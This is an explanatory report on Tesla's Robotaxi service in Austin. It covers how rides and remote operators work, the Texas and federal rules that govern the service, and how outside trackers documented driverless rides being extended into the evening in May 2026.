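# Tesla's driverless robotaxis in Austin begin evening service, May 2026

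## How the Robotaxi service works and who sets its limits

On 4 May 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, carried evening passengers with no employee in the car for the first time. Driverless rides in the city had previously ended in mid-afternoon, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* (2026).

Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service in which a customer orders a car through a phone app and the car drives itself to the destination. Tesla, the electric-car maker headed by Elon Musk, opened the service in Austin in June 2025. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Tesla had added five other cities in Texas and Florida by September 2026.

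### A ride from request to drop-off

The passenger signs in to the app with a Tesla account and enters a destination, which must be inside the service area, the mapped zone (or geofence) where Tesla accepts trips. The app shows a fare and a waiting time. Once the passenger confirms, a car drives to the pickup point and waits seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride. The passenger checks the licence plate, gets in, fastens the seat belt and taps a button to start, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi* help page.

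The car is usually a Model Y, a five-seat SUV that Tesla also sells to the public. (The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the service in September 2026.) The car uses cameras and detects approaching sirens by sound, but it has no lidar, the laser sensor that many rival robotaxis use. Its software is a version of Full Self-Driving, or FSD, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Despite its name, the version of FSD that Tesla sells to car owners requires a driver to watch the road at all times.

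During the trip, the passenger can tell the car to pull over or call a support agent through the touchscreen. The cabin camera and microphone are off by default. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists the exceptions: the camera comes on when the passenger asks for support, when the car checks which seats are occupied, and when an operator has to help in an emergency. At the destination, the passenger gets out and shuts the doors. The car then drives to a parking lot or charging station to wait for its next booking.

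If a robotaxi loses its data connection or a component fails, it flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police and fire crews. After a collision, the car stops, unlocks its doors and opens a voice link to support staff, who call 911 if nobody in the car answers, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* page. The self-driving mode stays off until a Tesla employee reviews the incident and switches it back on.

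### Staff outside the car

Tesla coordinates rides, charging and maintenance from a centre it calls Mission Control. It also employs remote operators who can help a car over a data link. Much of what outsiders know about these operators comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven developers of self-driving vehicles.

All seven use remote operators, mostly to give advice. When a car gets stuck or cannot interpret a situation, an operator offers guidance or approves a way forward, and the software keeps steering and braking. Tesla also lets its operators drive the car. In its letter to Markey, the company described this as "the final escalation maneuver" for rare cases, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. TechSpot reported that an operator can take control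 only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. The other six companies told Markey that their remote staff never drive, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*.

The low speed cap makes sense given the delay in the remote-driving link. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and more than 5 metres at 40 mph. Tesla did not give Markey an average or worst-case figure for its own delay.

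None of the seven companies disclosed how often operators step in, either. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, has about 70 operators on duty for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With about 43 cars per person, they cannot watch each car continuously. But without a count of interventions, outsiders cannot tell whether a car needs help once a week or on every trip.

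### What "unsupervised" means

Tesla calls a ride unsupervised when the car carries no safety monitor, a Tesla employee who can stop the car or take over. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that when the first such rides began there in January 2026, Musk announced drives "with no safety monitor in the car", and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that "a few" cars in the fleet would be unsupervised. "Driverless" means the same thing here, and in either case an employee may still be watching from somewhere else.

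It helps to separate four arrangements that people often run together:

| Arrangement | Where Tesla has used it | Unsupervised in Tesla's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in the driver's seat | San Francisco Bay Area | No |
| Employee in the front passenger seat | Austin, from June 2025 | No |
| Front row empty; staff in a following car or at a remote desk | Austin, from January 2026 | Yes |
| No human involvement of any kind | Nowhere | It would be, but Tesla does not run such a service |

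The table's descriptions of the Bay Area and Austin arrangements come from InsideEVs. The Drive (2026) reported that passengers' videos of the first rides of January 2026 showed Tesla employees in cars following the taxis, whose front seats were empty. All the evidence about Tesla's service concerns the rows above the bottom one, although readers new to the word "unsupervised" will probably picture the bottom row.

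Engineers describe automation with a different scale, which the standards body SAE International publishes as J3016. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes the FSD that Tesla sells to owners, the car steers and brakes but a person must supervise. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. Level 5 has no restriction on conditions.

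Tesla describes Robotaxi as Level 4, and already did so in its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, dated 21 August 2025, five months before it gave passengers in Austin a ride without a monitor. A Level 4 car can still carry a monitor, because the level describes what the system is designed to do, while "unsupervised" refers to staffing. A remote operator can also advise a Level 4 car, since the software still does the driving. When an operator drives the car remotely, a person rather than the software is driving, whatever the system's level.

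### The limits on the service

A driving system's operating conditions are the circumstances in which its makers mean it to work without human help. The technical name is operational design domain, or ODD. For a taxi service it is more useful to think of a list of separate limits, because the operator can loosen or tighten any one of them and leave the rest alone:

- **Hours.** At its launch in June 2025 the service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight.
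- **Area.** Trips had to stay inside a geofence that left out airports, as Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* noted along with the hours.
- **Weather.** Tesla declares the cars fit for light and moderate rain, fog and snow. They take no new rides when it expects flooding, heavy rain or other extreme conditions.
- **Road type.** Tesla's declaration takes in every public road, freeways included, as well as car parks and garages.
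- **Speed.** Tesla publishes no figure for the software's own driving, only that the cars adjust to the flow of traffic.
- **Number of cars.** Tesla had 42 vehicles on the Texas register on 28 May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).
- **Riders.** Only invited customers could ride at first. Under Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* a person must be 18 to book, and children under 13 may not ride at all.

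The last two are business decisions and fall outside the engineering definition of an ODD. They are listed because they also determine how much the system drives and how many people it exposes to a mistake.

The service Tesla offers differs from the one it declares, and the clearest example is its hours. The August 2025 plan described the cars as operating "at all times of day and night", but the service still closed for part of the night then. Round-the-clock service in Austin began on 11 December 2025, according to *Methodology*, the guide to Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that follows the fleet. But after January, the cars without monitors ran shorter hours than the service as a whole, and the change of 4 May affected only those shorter hours.

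Tesla's declared operating conditions had included darkness for at least eight months, so evening service was not an expansion of the operational design domain (ODD), although Teslarati presented it as one. Teslarati defined the ODD as the conditions in which the system "is approved to operate safely without human intervention", but no such approval existed.

### Who decides

Austin's city government does not set the service's limits, because Texas law bars cities from imposing any regulation on the operation of automated vehicles. Before the 2025 launch, a spokesman for the city's transportation department told Fortune (2025) that the city could not even require Tesla to hand over information in advance, because it had no enforcement authority under state law.

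When Robotaxi started, Texas did not require operators to apply for state authorisation to run vehicles without a driver. Under the statute then in force, an automated vehicle could use public roads, with or without a person inside, if it was capable of obeying traffic law, carried a recording device, complied with federal law (including vehicle safety standards), was registered and titled in Texas, and was insured.

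The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, now requires a company that carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver to have an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The act also added a sixth condition, that the vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" (a stable stop) if the driving system fails. Operating without authorisation is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

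The act took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's detailed rules did. The rules took effect on 27 February 2026, making the deadline 28 May, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page. The department began accepting applications on 21 April, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). Tesla's authorisation appeared in the state's records on 28 May, EVMagz (2026) reported.

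In a short application, the company gives its contact details and each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model. It also states in writing that the vehicles meet the six conditions and certifies that it has given the Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The DMV must approve the application if the paperwork is complete. There is no fee, driving test or expiry date.

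The form does not include service hours. The City of Austin noticed this while the rules were in draft and asked the DMV to make companies report major changes to their operating conditions. The Texas DMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that the statute does not expressly require such reports and that the department had no power to add the requirement. A company may have to update its statement if a change affects one of the six conditions or the emergency plan. Adding a car to the fleet always requires an update within 30 days.

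The DMV also rejected other requests from the city. The city wanted applicants to disclose their SAE level, but the DMV judged that requiring this was outside its authority. The city also wanted the rules to make clear whether they apply to a car that a remote person is operating. The DMV replied that the statute already answers this, because a "human driver" must be *in* the vehicle. Texas therefore still counts a Robotaxi under remote control as a car without a human driver.

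Once a company is operating, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its authorisation for a vehicle only if it finds that the vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department must then give the company time to fix the problem. If the company fails to do so and the restriction takes effect, it can demand a hearing, and the restriction lapses automatically if none takes place within 60 days. The DMV could presumably ban night driving this way, but only after a finding of danger. The public can now prompt the process through an online complaint channel that the department opened when enforcement began, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

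The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and their equipment at the federal level. It writes the safety standards that vehicles must meet, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. It also collects crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles, opens investigations, and can order a recall when it finds a safety defect. It does not license taxi services, set their hours or examine a driving system before a company puts it on the road. Its standards matter most for unusual designs, such as a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Texas authorises companies but leaves the vehicle model to federal law, so it is up to NHTSA to determine whether such a car meets federal standards. The agency has opened an investigation into the Cybercab, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). Markey's office found no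 federal standards for the work of remote operators.

Tesla did not need anyone's permission to run driverless cars into the evening on 4 May. The authorisation requirement would not take effect for another 24 days, and it would have made no difference anyway because the authorisation does not specify hours. The 2025 act also brings robotaxi services under the state's ordinary ride-hailing law, which has its own company permit, but the act's provisions on ride-hailing do not mention operating hours either. The city had no say, and NHTSA does not approve operating hours. Tesla set the earlier mid-afternoon limit itself and could lift it when it chose.

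### How outsiders count the cars

Tesla had no duty to report the change, so the news came from a post on X by the website Robotaxi Tracker. Teslarati based its article on that post. A Texas A&M engineering student built the site, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* (2025), and many of the fleet figures in press coverage come from it.

People who spot or ride in a robotaxi send the site its licence plate and a photograph, and administrators check each submission before adding the car to the list. Separately, the site's software checks Tesla's app for waiting times at fixed points around the city. Ethan McKanna, who runs the site, said in Futurism's *Small Time* that his server did this every five minutes at about ten points in each service area. The site records the service as available at a point if the app returns a number of minutes, and as unavailable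 if it returns "high demand" or an error.

Both methods have limitations, which Robotaxi Tracker acknowledges. The site's list omits cars that nobody has reported, so it can fall well short of the true fleet. Its count of *active* cars can also fall below the official figure because a company may register a car and leave it parked. In the week before 26 May 2026, the site counted 20 unsupervised cars carrying passengers in Texas, less than half of the 42 that Tesla had registered, according to EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026).

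A waiting time at 8 p.m. is good evidence that Tesla is offering rides then, but it doesn't show whether the car will have a safety monitor in it. The site's published method includes no rule for classing a car as unsupervised. The report of 4 May presumably rests on what riders saw. That is decent evidence that unsupervised evening rides took place, but much weaker evidence of how many there were.

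## From safety monitors to driverless rides by day, June 2025 to April 2026

### The limits at launch

In January 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla felt confident of starting a robotaxi service in Austin in June with "no one in the car", Mathews (2025) reported. In May he told CNBC that the service would begin with about 10 vehicles and grow to thousands if the launch went without incident, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxis will be on Austin roads this June, says Elon Musk*. Tesla opened Robotaxi on 22 June with about 10 cars, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat on every ride.

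Tesla did not publish the exact number of cars. Musk had indicated that he wanted around a dozen to limit the risk, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*. Dezeen put the fleet at 10 or more. Six days after the launch, Juurikas (2025) reported at least 11, all new Model Ys, in *Tesla robotaxi roundup*. The cars served an area of about 20 square miles in the south of the city.

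Two days before the opening, Tesla let Sawyer Merritt, a well-known Tesla enthusiast, post the rules on X. *Tesla Robotaxi arrives with a chaperone in the front seat* (ArenaEV, 2025) reports that booking was by invitation only, the service closed at midnight, and airport trips were banned. Each rider could bring one adult guest, and Tesla warned that bad weather might interrupt the service. Staff also watched the cars remotely, and every trip cost a flat $4.20, according to Fortune (2025).

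Malay Mail (2025) reported that Tesla also planned to keep the cars away from difficult intersections. Riders could not have seen that limit on the map, because a car can drive around an intersection without leaving the service area. The 20-square-mile service area therefore probably overstates how much of the local road network the software had to handle.

Elluswamy posted a photograph of Tesla's command centre that showed 112 rides and 499 miles on the first day, about 4.5 miles a ride. Most of the passengers were influencers friendly to Tesla, many of them from out of town, but one of them filmed his car starting a left turn, swerving back and travelling briefly in a lane for oncoming traffic. Hetzner noted that it was unclear how much control the employee in the passenger seat had over the car.

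### A wider area and longer hours, with staff still aboard

Over the next four months Tesla enlarged the Austin service area four times. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) gives the dates, which it takes from Teslarati. The main changes up to January 2026 were these:

| Date | Change in Austin |
|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | Service opens: about 20 square miles, 6 a.m. to midnight |
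| July 2025 | First enlargement of the service area |
| Early August 2025 | Second enlargement |
| Late August 2025 | Third enlargement |
| September 2025 | Closing time moves from midnight to 2 a.m. |
| Late October 2025 | Fourth enlargement |
| 11 December 2025 | Round-the-clock service begins, by Robotaxi Tracker's account |
| 22 January 2026 | First public rides without a safety monitor |

By December the area covered about 173 square miles, according to Particle's news summary *Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Will Go Driverless*. That figure may predate the October enlargement, in which case the area was larger. Either way, it had grown at least eightfold in half a year.

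The fleet grew much more slowly than the service area. Independent estimates in December ranged from 15 to 30 cars, Particle reported, and Jalopnik's count from late 2025 was 34. With 30 cars in 173 square miles, there was about one car for every six square miles, compared with roughly one for every two at launch. Tesla said it would bring the fleet to about 60 before the end of December, which would have restored some of the lost density.

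Tesla could expand the service area quickly because every car still carried an employee who could stop it. Adding a neighbourhood under those conditions was a much weaker commitment than sending empty cars there. By September the employee sat in the front passenger seat on city streets but moved behind the wheel for highway trips, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says Tesla will take Safety Drivers out of Robotaxi*. Tesla presumably wanted someone who could steer and brake at highway speeds.

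Sources disagree about the service's hours. *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), published on Basenor, a blog run by a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that closing time moved to 2 a.m. in September and stayed there until August 2026. Robotaxi Tracker instead dates the start of round-the-clock service to 11 December 2025. It is the better source because it checks the app directly, though that does not reveal Tesla's official timetable. By both accounts, passengers in Austin could book a car with a monitor late at night well before they could book one without a monitor in the evening.

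### The first rides without a monitor

In December 2025 people in Austin filmed at least two robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and Musk confirmed that tests were under way, as Landymore reported in *We're Bracing for an Accident*. Cars had already driven on Austin's city streets with an empty driver's seat, but these test cars had no occupants at all. At about the same time, Musk told an audience at a programming contest run by his company xAI that the safety monitors would be gone in about three weeks. He called driving without supervision "pretty much solved".

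Paying passengers got their first rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. Elluswamy said Tesla would mix "a few" driverless cars in with the monitored fleet and raise their share over time, Claims Journal reported. Tesla never gave a more exact number. The earliest riders to post videos were not typical customers. They included a former Tesla AI engineer, whose clip Musk shared, and Joe Tegtmeyer, a drone operator who follows the company closely. Electrek, however, wrote at the time that the paying public was still getting monitors.

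Tegtmeyer's footage also showed a black Tesla following close behind each taxi. ArenaEV (2026) concluded that Tesla had moved the safety monitor into a second car instead of removing human supervision. That conclusion is fair, though the two arrangements offer different protection. An employee in the passenger seat can stop the car within a second or two of seeing a problem. An employee in a following car can reach a stranded taxi quickly, but sees less of what lies ahead and needs some kind of remote command to intervene. Tesla has not explained what its following staff could do, and it is unclear how long the company continued the practice.

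The cars following the robotaxis matter when estimating Tesla's progress, because a driverless ride with an escort takes at least as many employees as a ride with a monitor. Tesla had shown that it would let the software drive without anyone in reach of the controls, but it had not yet saved any labour, which it would need to do to grow the service cheaply.

Elluswamy's promise of a rising share is also imprecise. Tesla could keep it by adding driverless cars or by withdrawing monitored ones, and the share of cars does not show how many hours a day each kind works. In late April Tesla was still running both kinds. *Robotaxi Report #4* (Juurikas, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi drove past their restaurant and let them out a quarter of a mile away, in 91°F heat. An employee in the car did not correct the mistake, and the support line did not help. Juurikas guessed that the employee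 was allowed to intervene only for safety, and that Tesla was using such cars to fill in when driverless ones were unavailable.

### The stop in mid-afternoon

Those times included every evening. Until 4 May 2026, only cars with monitors ran after mid-afternoon. Robotaxi Tracker's post about the change gives no starting date for this limit, but it must have begun between 22 January, when the driverless rides started, and late April. Tesla most likely applied it from the beginning, when it had only a few driverless cars and was having employees follow them, but no public record confirms this.

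Tesla does not appear to have announced or explained the limit. Darkness alone does not seem to account for it, although Teslarati described the old schedule as "daylight hours". The sun sets in Austin at about 6 p.m. in late January and about 8 p.m. in late April, so a service that ended in mid-afternoon stopped several hours before sunset, and by April around five hours before. If Tesla had wanted only to avoid the dark, it could have run the cars later and moved the closing time as the days lengthened.

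Other explanations better account for the mid-afternoon cutoff. Schools let out and the evening rush begins around then, so Tesla may have wanted to keep the cars out of the heaviest traffic. Low sun in the late afternoon can also dazzle a camera. Staffing may have been the reason if each driverless car needed an employee to follow it or watch it remotely, since a single shift starting in the early morning would end at about that hour. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, and more than one may have applied.

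### Dallas and Houston start with evenings included

On 18 April 2026 Tesla opened Robotaxi in Dallas and Houston without safety monitors from the first day. By 27 April observers had spotted only two cars in each city, according to Juurikas. The Houston zone covered roughly 25 square miles, and the Dallas zone centred on Highland Park, a wealthy enclave north of downtown. Teslarati reported that driverless cars there ran in the evening from the start, while those in Austin, where Tesla had ten months of experience, still stopped in the afternoon.

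The software does not explain the difference. On Tesla's first-quarter earnings call, a few days after the launches, Elluswamy said that the cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston all ran variants of version 14.3 of FSD, according to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). If that version was fit to drive in Dallas at 8 p.m., a general inability to drive after dark was not what kept Austin's cars off the road at the same hour.

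One plausible reason is that Tesla already had cars with safety monitors in Austin to cover the evening, so customers lost little when the driverless cars stopped. Dallas and Houston had no monitored cars, so a mid-afternoon limit would have shut the whole service before most people wanted to go out.

The small fleets would also have made evenings easier to supervise. Two cars in a city need at most two people watching them. Austin had more cars over a much larger area, and extending their hours would have meant a second shift for everyone who watched them. A third possibility is that Tesla tests each place separately and found Austin's evening traffic harder. Musk said on the call that Tesla would release the version of FSD for car owners gradually, as it confirmed each area to be safe, and he mentioned complex intersections and bad road markings as local hazards. This would explain a difference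 between cities, but Tesla knew Austin's roads best, which counts against it.

Austin's driverless cars began evening service 16 days after Tesla opened service in Dallas and Houston. Tesla may have used those two cities as a small trial before extending the hours of its larger Austin fleet, though it has not said so. Sixteen days with four known cars would have produced little evidence about rare accidents.

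### Tesla's argument for going slowly

Since before the service opened, Tesla has given safety as its reason for expanding slowly. Around 10 June 2025, when a fan on X asked when public rides would begin, Musk gave the date as 22 June and added, "We are being super paranoid about safety, so the date could shift" (Hetzner, 2025, *Tesla bulls have been waiting years for this day*). Later in 2025, he also said Tesla was being cautious because even one accident would be front-page news around the world.

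He made the argument at greater length on the April 2026 call. Tesla was taking "a very cautious approach", he said, and the limiting factor was "rigorous validation", meaning the work of checking that the software is safe before using it more widely. He said that the expansion had not caused a single accident or injury. (Tesla had reported eight crashes in Austin to regulators in 2025, all with monitors aboard, so this can be true only of a narrower set of rides.)

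Elluswamy said Tesla decides whether to expand based on its own testing and on data from customers' cars, which had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD. The company runs a large fleet of test cars across the United States, with people in them. When one of those people takes over from the software, engineers work out what would have happened otherwise, partly by repeating the situation on the road and partly by simulating it.

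An investor had written in to ask why, if validation was the bottleneck, Tesla didn't put thousands of robotaxis on the road to finish it sooner. Rough arithmetic supports the investor's point. To be 95% confident that a system injures someone less than once in a million miles, an operator needs about three million miles without an injury. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance, while a thousand would take a month. Juurikas reported that Robotaxi had covered 1.7 million paid miles in total by the end of March, including rides with staff aboard.

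But a thousand cars would also put the public at risk from software whose safety is still in doubt. Tesla therefore relies on miles driven by its customers, who can intervene to prevent a crash. Their corrections also hide how the software would have done alone. Tesla has to simulate those outcomes, so its confidence in the software is justified only if the simulator is accurate. When an analyst from Wells Fargo asked which measures the company relied on and where they stood, Elluswamy said that Tesla tracked interventions, accidents and fatalities per mile, but he gave no values.

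Musk then gave a rather different explanation, that much of what held back wider deployment was "convenience issues". He said the cars were so cautious that they got stuck. Some were "scared" to cross railway lines, and others waited at a red light that never changed. Some circled the block endlessly because roadworks had closed the street they needed to enter. In one case, about a dozen robotaxis queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that had been in a crash and was not going to move. Musk said these, rather than direct safety issues, were "by far" the problems Tesla had to resolve.

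Musk also said that Tesla knew of major improvements that would make the software safer, and that it would not be right to expand on a very large scale before finishing them. The next big rewrite, version 15, was due by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Yet when an investor asked whether version 14.3 was still "the last piece of the puzzle" for driverless service, he said it was.

### The targets Tesla missed

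Musk predicted much faster progress during this period. In July 2025 he said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, according to MotorBiscuit. In September he wrote that there "should be no safety driver by end of year", Teslarati reported.

| When Musk spoke | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Rides in Austin with nobody else in the car by June 2025 | First such rides on 22 January 2026 |
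| May 2025 | About 10 cars at first, then thousands if all went well | Dozens in Austin by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | Access for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Robotaxi in one city, with monitors, plus a Bay Area service with drivers |
| September 2025 | No safety drivers by the end of 2025 | Monitors still on some Austin rides in late April 2026 |
| December 2025 | Monitors gone from Austin in about three weeks | A few cars without them after about six weeks |

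The last monitors seem to have left the Austin fleet only in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Tesla gave its first driverless ride three weeks after its end-of-2025 target, a trivial delay for a new technology, but it fell far short of its targets for scale. Investors had taken those targets seriously. In July 2025, Deutsche Bank expected the fleet to pass 1,000 vehicles within six to nine months, according to *Tesla faces bumpy ride in H2, but real story is autonomy, robots*. In January 2026, when Tesla removed the first safety monitors, the bank's analysts judged the rollout to be "clearly tracking behind schedule". When the nine months ended in April, there were two known cars in Dallas, two in Houston and a few dozen in Austin.

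The bank judged Tesla against forecasts, including its own, so its verdict doesn't show whether a faster rollout would have been safe. A company may be right to miss a deadline if meeting it would be reckless. The missed targets are more useful as evidence of what Tesla believed about its software in 2025 and how far those beliefs were from what happened.

### Caution or unready software?

Teslarati attributes the slow growth in Austin to Tesla's wish to put safety first. The missed targets suggest that the software was not ready. For most of the period, these two explanations describe the same situation.

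Had Tesla been certain that its software could drive a thousand cars around Austin without hurting anyone, caution would have barely delayed it. If safety is holding back the rollout, then either the software is not yet safe enough or Tesla can't yet show that it is. Musk acknowledged some of both in April, when he said that known safety improvements were still to come and that validation was the limit.

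The "convenience issues" are part of the same problem as safety, and Musk was wrong to treat the stalling as separate and less important. When a self-driving car's software can't reliably identify what is around it, the car can stop or carry on. With a given version of the software, engineers can make the car stop more readily, which prevents some crashes but leaves more cars stuck in traffic, or less readily, which does the reverse. Reducing both crashes and stalling requires software that identifies its surroundings more reliably. A robotaxi that will not cross a railway line may well be safe, but that is because its makers have programmed it to stop early.

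The order of events also suggests that caution doesn't fully explain why the forecast failed. Musk was already "super paranoid" in June 2025, before he forecast service for half the country. If he meant both statements, he believed Tesla could be that careful and still expand that fast, so that level of caution cannot be why the forecast failed. Either the software improved more slowly than he expected, or proving it safe took longer, or he never meant the forecast as a serious plan.

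Regulation explains little of what happened, although Musk had made the July forecast subject to approval. Texas required no state authorisation at the time, and in California, the most populous state, Tesla had not applied for a permit to test without safety drivers by January 2026, Claims Journal reported.

One version of the safety argument would compete with the idea that the software wasn't ready. Tesla might have had a system good enough to expand but held it back for fear of what a single well-publicised crash would do to the company. The afternoon limit in Austin offers some support for this, since Tesla was willing to run the same software after dark in Dallas and Houston. The safety monitors are evidence against this. Tesla paid an employee to sit in every Austin car for seven months, and in many of them for longer, even though the purpose of the project was to remove those employees.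 If the software had been finished, Tesla would have had strong reasons to stop paying for them sooner.

Tesla may have limited the hours by choice or because of staffing, but it more likely used monitors and a small fleet because of the software's limits. Tesla could largely settle the question by publishing monthly figures for how often its cars needed human help per mile. A high rate that fell slowly would suggest that the software was holding the service back, while a rate that was already very low in 2025 would support the claim that Tesla chose to wait.

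## Driverless rides in Austin continue into the evening, 4 May 2026

### The evidence for the change

The main evidence is Robotaxi Tracker's two-sentence post on X, which described the Austin service as "operating unsupervised in the evenings for the first time today". Joey Klender based an article on the post for Teslarati, a news site devoted to Tesla. He quoted nobody from Tesla and no passengers, and gave no closing time.

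Robotaxi Tracker has an iPhone app that automatically uploads its users' trips, so the site may have had a time-stamped record of an evening ride. But someone in or near the car would still have had to notice that the front seats were empty.

Other accounts on X spread the news. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 29 Units Across Texas* (2026), a running log on the accessory seller's blog, reported that Tesla had made no announcement but that "riders and observers" had confirmed driverless cars after dark. Basenor does not name any riders or describe any trips. Its listed sources are all posts by three X accounts that follow Tesla closely, and at least one of those accounts was repeating Robotaxi Tracker's data, so the reports may all come from one observation.

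The first driverless evening may well have been Sunday 3 May, a day earlier than reported. Basenor gives the times of posts in Coordinated Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of Austin in May. The post it cites for the start of night operations, by the Tesla enthusiast Sawyer Merritt, appears to be one from 00:23 on 4 May, which was 7:23 p.m. on 3 May in Austin. Teslarati may well have taken its date from the timestamp on the tracker's post. The sun was still up at 7:23 p.m., so Merritt was reporting an evening service before it had run after dark.

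Tesla said that it had increased the number of driverless cars in Austin, without giving a figure, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026). A month later it used X to announce a larger driverless area. It may have said nothing about the driverless evening rides because its advertised hours would not have needed to change. Cars with monitors already kept the service open at night, and Tesla had told its first riders that they could find the operating hours in the app, as Electrek reported at the launch.

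Tesla probably did extend driverless rides into the evening. It was moving cars from monitored to driverless operation that same week. By August, Engadget reported, every Austin ride the tracker logged was driverless, and the service was then open until 10 p.m. But there is no description of the first evening, including how many trips the cars made, how late they ran, or whether anyone had to help them.

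### The limits Tesla lifted and kept

Tesla no longer ended driverless rides in mid-afternoon, but it did not publish a new closing time. Sources disagree on whether the service as a whole closed at 2 a.m. or ran all night, and driverless rides may well have stopped before the rest of the service did. When Tesla shortened the hours in August, Basenor linked the cut to a wish for fewer human-supervised rides, which suggests that monitors were still covering some late-night trips during the summer.

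The service area for driverless cars did not change, and it was much smaller than the area on the app's map. The whole Austin zone covered about 245 square miles by the end of March, when Tesla slightly enlarged the part open to cars without monitors, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026). Until 3 June those cars could work only in a small part of South Austin, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026). Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Zone in Austin More Than Doubles in Size* (2026) implies that the driverless area covered less than about 123 square miles in May, if it more than doubled to reach 245 in June. Any robotaxi that picked up a passenger in the north of the city at 8 p.m. on 4 May would still have had a monitor in the car.

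Highways remained closed to driverless cars, though Klender listed them among the things Tesla might add later. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a passenger in September spent 70 minutes on a 10-minute trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, because the Cybercab could not take the highway. The night driving was therefore on city streets, where speeds are lower and street lamps more common, but people on foot and cyclists are more likely to be in the road.

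Tesla warned at launch that it might restrict the service in bad weather, and there is no sign that it relaxed this warning in May. Klender mentioned more varied weather as another possible later step. There is also no sign that Tesla set a lower speed limit for night driving. Austin Police Lieutenant William White, who oversees the safety of self-driving vehicles for the city, told Reuters that on test rides in 2025 the cars had consistently driven 5 mph above the posted limit. Tesla told him that keeping up with traffic was safer. White replied that the police would never advise programming a car to speed.

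Tesla also kept its remote staff. By late March it seemed to have replaced the cars that followed its robotaxis with remote monitoring, according to Electrek. The remote staff worked from Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). In Dallas, a Reuters reporter's car missed the same left turn four times. He described the problem to a remote attendant and the car made the turn soon afterwards, but it is unclear whether the attendant had done anything. Longer driverless hours presumably meant longer hours for the remote staff, but Tesla has not disclosed how many were on duty.

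Tesla kept both monitored and driverless cars in Austin, but the driverless share grew from under a third to more than half in three weeks. On 21 April the city had more than 40 robotaxis, of which only about a dozen were driverless, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). By 13 May Robotaxi Tracker listed 48 cars carrying passengers there, 27 of them driverless, as reported in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026). Basenor reported that four of the cars had switched from monitored to driverless on 4 May. Because Tesla sent out more cars without monitors and began running them later at about the same time, it would be hard to attribute any change in the safety record to darkness alone.

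### The driverless fleet in early May

Basenor's log has the only count for 4 May: 25 driverless cars in Austin, 5 in Dallas and 6 in Houston, 36 in all. Basenor is a shop's blog, and its arithmetic is unreliable. Its table gives the previous total as 29, although the previous figures for the three cities add up to 32. The city figures themselves fit well with the counts on either side of them:

| Date in 2026 | Austin | Dallas | Houston | Reported by |
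|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 19 | 3 | 3 | Electrek |
| 3 May | 21 | 5 | 6 | Basenor |
| 4 May | 25 | 5 | 6 | Basenor |
| 7 May | 27 | 5 | 6 | Basenor |
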